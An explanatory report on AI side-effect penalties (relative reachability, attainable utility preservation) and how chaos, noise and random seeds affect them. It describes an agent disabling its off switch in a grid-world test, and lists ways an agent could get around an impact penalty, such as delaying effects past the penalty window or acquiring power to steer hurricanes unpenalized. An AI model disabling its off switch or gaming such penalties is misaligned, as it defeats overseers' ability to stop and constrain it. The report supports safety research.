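Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility penalties with and without counting gains. In one of their grid worlds, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With an inaction baseline, the penalties that counted only losses let the agent disable the switch, while those that also counted gains did not. The researchers warn that counting gains can also discourage changes people want.

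### Exact states and coarse goals

Relative reachability can't use exact states in a chaotic world. Suppose the world has 1,000 bits and evolves deterministically, and an agent will make 100 yes-or-no choices. From any starting point, it can end up in at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If the dynamics scatter those end states as though at random, the states it can reach after making breakfast almost certainly don't overlap with those it can reach after staying idle. An agent that makes breakfast can therefore no longer reach any of the exact end states it could have reached by staying idle. The same is true if it launches a missile, so both actions get the same penalty.

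Noise changes the result but doesn't fix it. If the world is noisy enough, no policy can make one exact state more likely than another, and every action has a penalty of zero. (Both results are derived here.)

Krakovna accepts that nobody can preserve reversibility in a chaotic world, but thinks a penalty could preserve options. If one of the goals is to have vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even though the air molecules end up in different places on every path. She wants the description of the world to be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. For example, it might distinguish green vases from red ones but ignore the positions of their molecules. She suggests that an agent trained on household tasks might learn suitable features by itself, though she hadn't tried this.

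Coarse goals help because V_g is an expected value. The agent averages over everything it doesn't know in each of the two worlds, then subtracts one average from the other. Comparing forecasts follows the same order, so unforeseen butterfly effects cancel (derived here). If each of twenty coasts has a 5% risk of a hurricane and the agent can't steer, the highest probability it can achieve for the goal "a hurricane hits coast 7" is 5%, whether or not it makes breakfast.

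### Gaining the power to steer

Now suppose the agent builds instruments and a weather model that let it aim the hurricane. The highest probability it can achieve for "a hurricane hits coast 7" rises from 5% to nearly 100%, and the same is true for the other nineteen coasts. Attainable utility preservation averages such changes across goals, and each of these goals adds about 0.95 to the sum before averaging. No hurricane has moved yet, and the forecasts for all twenty coasts may still be 5%, so a penalty on outcomes would be zero. The relative reachability penalty would also be zero in the version that counts only losses.

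In the hidden-coin model, a device that reveals the coin raises the attainable value of both "hurricane" and "no hurricane" from ½ to 1. The penalty for acquiring the device is ½, whatever the agent plans to do with it (both examples are derived here). This penalty is another incentive to stay ignorant, but it applies to knowledge that gives the agent control. It would still discourage the agent from inspecting the lever at the dam.

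However, the penalty applies to gaining an ability, not to having one. If an idle agent could look at the coin later, V_g already includes that possibility, and looking now adds nothing. Arbital proposed an extreme test of this kind, in which an AI suddenly has perfect control over every particle in the universe. Turner notes that every effect is then reversible, so the differences in attainable utility vanish. His proposal passes the test only because of a special rule, and he calls the result trivial. The proposal scales every penalty by the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and if that impact is zero, the rule sets every penalty too high for the agent to act.

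In ordinary cases, the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1, because its goal is worth at most 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty. This turns the reply to Yudkowsky's nanotechnology objection into a theorem, but the theorem has the same weakness as the reply, since it doesn't rule out a harmful action that the measure scores too low.

Turner lists several ways an agent might get around a penalty on its impact. It might delay the impact until after the period the penalty covers, or set events in motion early that reduce a later penalty. Chaos suits the delaying strategy because a small push takes time to grow. In the doubling map, a push of one billionth has almost no effect for the first twenty steps, so a penalty that covers only the next fifteen steps would miss it. Turner proposed also penalizing any action that doesn't help with the agent's main goal, and hoped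 this would rule out such tricks.

### Which goals to count

Krakovna and Turner disagree about where the goals should come from. Turner thinks that for advanced agents almost any set will do, even a random one, because power helps with nearly every goal. He considers it an advantage that the method needs no list of effects or information about human values. Krakovna expects random goals to be mostly about things like the positions of air molecules. She doubts that any impact measure can be useful without some information about what people care about, though she thinks that information may be easier to supply than a full account of human values. Turner answers that his measure is about how well the agent can bring about the observations it wants, not about states of the world.

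The hidden-coin model suggests that Krakovna and Turner are each right about something (derived here). Take a goal that depends on a chaotic detail of the air. An agent that can't steer the air achieves this goal half the time, whether or not it has broken a vase, so a penalty built from such goals would not detect the broken vase, as Krakovna fears. But an agent that learns to control the air can achieve the goal every time, so the same penalty would detect its new power to steer, as Turner hopes.

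Turner also suggests using a single goal, which is that the agent stays switched on. In Chaotic Hurricanes, destroying the industrial countries would leave fewer people able to switch the agent off. If its chance of staying on rose from 90% to 99%, the difference would be 0.09. But if it sent a hurricane to a village where nobody had any power over the agent, the difference would be zero, so a penalty on power can miss harm to powerless people.

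### Tests in random and chaotic environments

Most experiments with these penalties used small grid worlds where nothing happens by chance. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such deterministic worlds, their 2020 method never gives the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. The proof doesn't extend to worlds with randomness, and Krakovna explained why with a variant of the sushi example in which there is a 10% chance that a person comes in and eats the sushi. The agent shouldn't take the sushi away if the person was going to come, and it shouldn't destroy the sushi if they weren't. A penalty based on the average of the two cases can't capture both requirements.

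For example, an agent could lock the person out every day and throw away the sushi on a random tenth of the days. The sushi disappears 10% of the time whether or not the agent interferes, so a penalty based on comparing forecasts is zero. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the simulator's random seed, so that the same chance events occur with and without the agent's action. Whether the sushi disappears then differs between the two cases in 18% of runs, so the penalty is no longer zero.

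But fixing the random seed means forecasting the difference, and in a chaotic simulator it brings back the butterfly effects. Ordinary cooling would again move 5.7 hurricanes. A designer could perhaps fix the seed for events like a person's decision to come in, and draw new random weather each time. This report derived these consequences itself. Krakovna found the fix unsatisfying because no one can set a seed for the real world.

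*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) deals with chaos in the opposite way. SafeLife is a set of puzzles in a world of cells whose patterns can grow chaotically. To test for side effects, it samples 1,000 successive states from a world where the agent did nothing and 1,000 from the world after the agent acted, then compares the two distributions. The result doesn't depend on when each chaotic pattern appears. An agent that made a pattern appear at one chosen moment would also barely affect the result, since one state in 1,000 changes the distribution by at most 0.1% (derived here). In 2021 Krakovna said that a scaled-up version of attainable utility preservation had given encouraging results in SafeLife, which was, as far as she knew, the most complex environment where anyone had tried impact measures.

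Newer work still builds on the same ideas. On side effects, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites papers from 2017 to 2020. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with inaction at that step, using several imagined value functions, and averages only the negative changes. An agent with this penalty could learn to steer hurricanes without being penalized, because gaining an ability isn't a negative change.

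*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compared shared and independent randomness directly, although it measured an agent's credit and not its side effects. In the benchmark, several agents fight a simulated fire that spreads partly by chance. An agent's credit is the change in the team's reward when the simulation removes that agent's placements. The experiment calculated this for 256 cases, each with 256 pairs of random draws, once using the same draws with and without the agent's placements and once using independent draws.

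With the same draws, the credit didn't vary at all in 196 of the 256 cases. Removing the placements left the simulation's combined fields unchanged in 76 cases, so in at least 120 of the 196 it changed the fields but had the same effect on the reward for every draw. Most of these effects were therefore not chaotic. In a chaotic fire, a small change would soon make the two versions as different as two unrelated fires, and sharing the draws would no longer reduce the variation (derived here).

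Researchers could test how a penalty responds to deliberate steering by running the same agent twice in a chaotic environment, once with access to the hidden details that determine the effects of its actions and once without. In both runs, the agent would have the same task and earn extra reward if a certain chaotic event occurred. A good penalty would let the agent do the task in both runs, and would rise only when the agent used the hidden details to cause the event.
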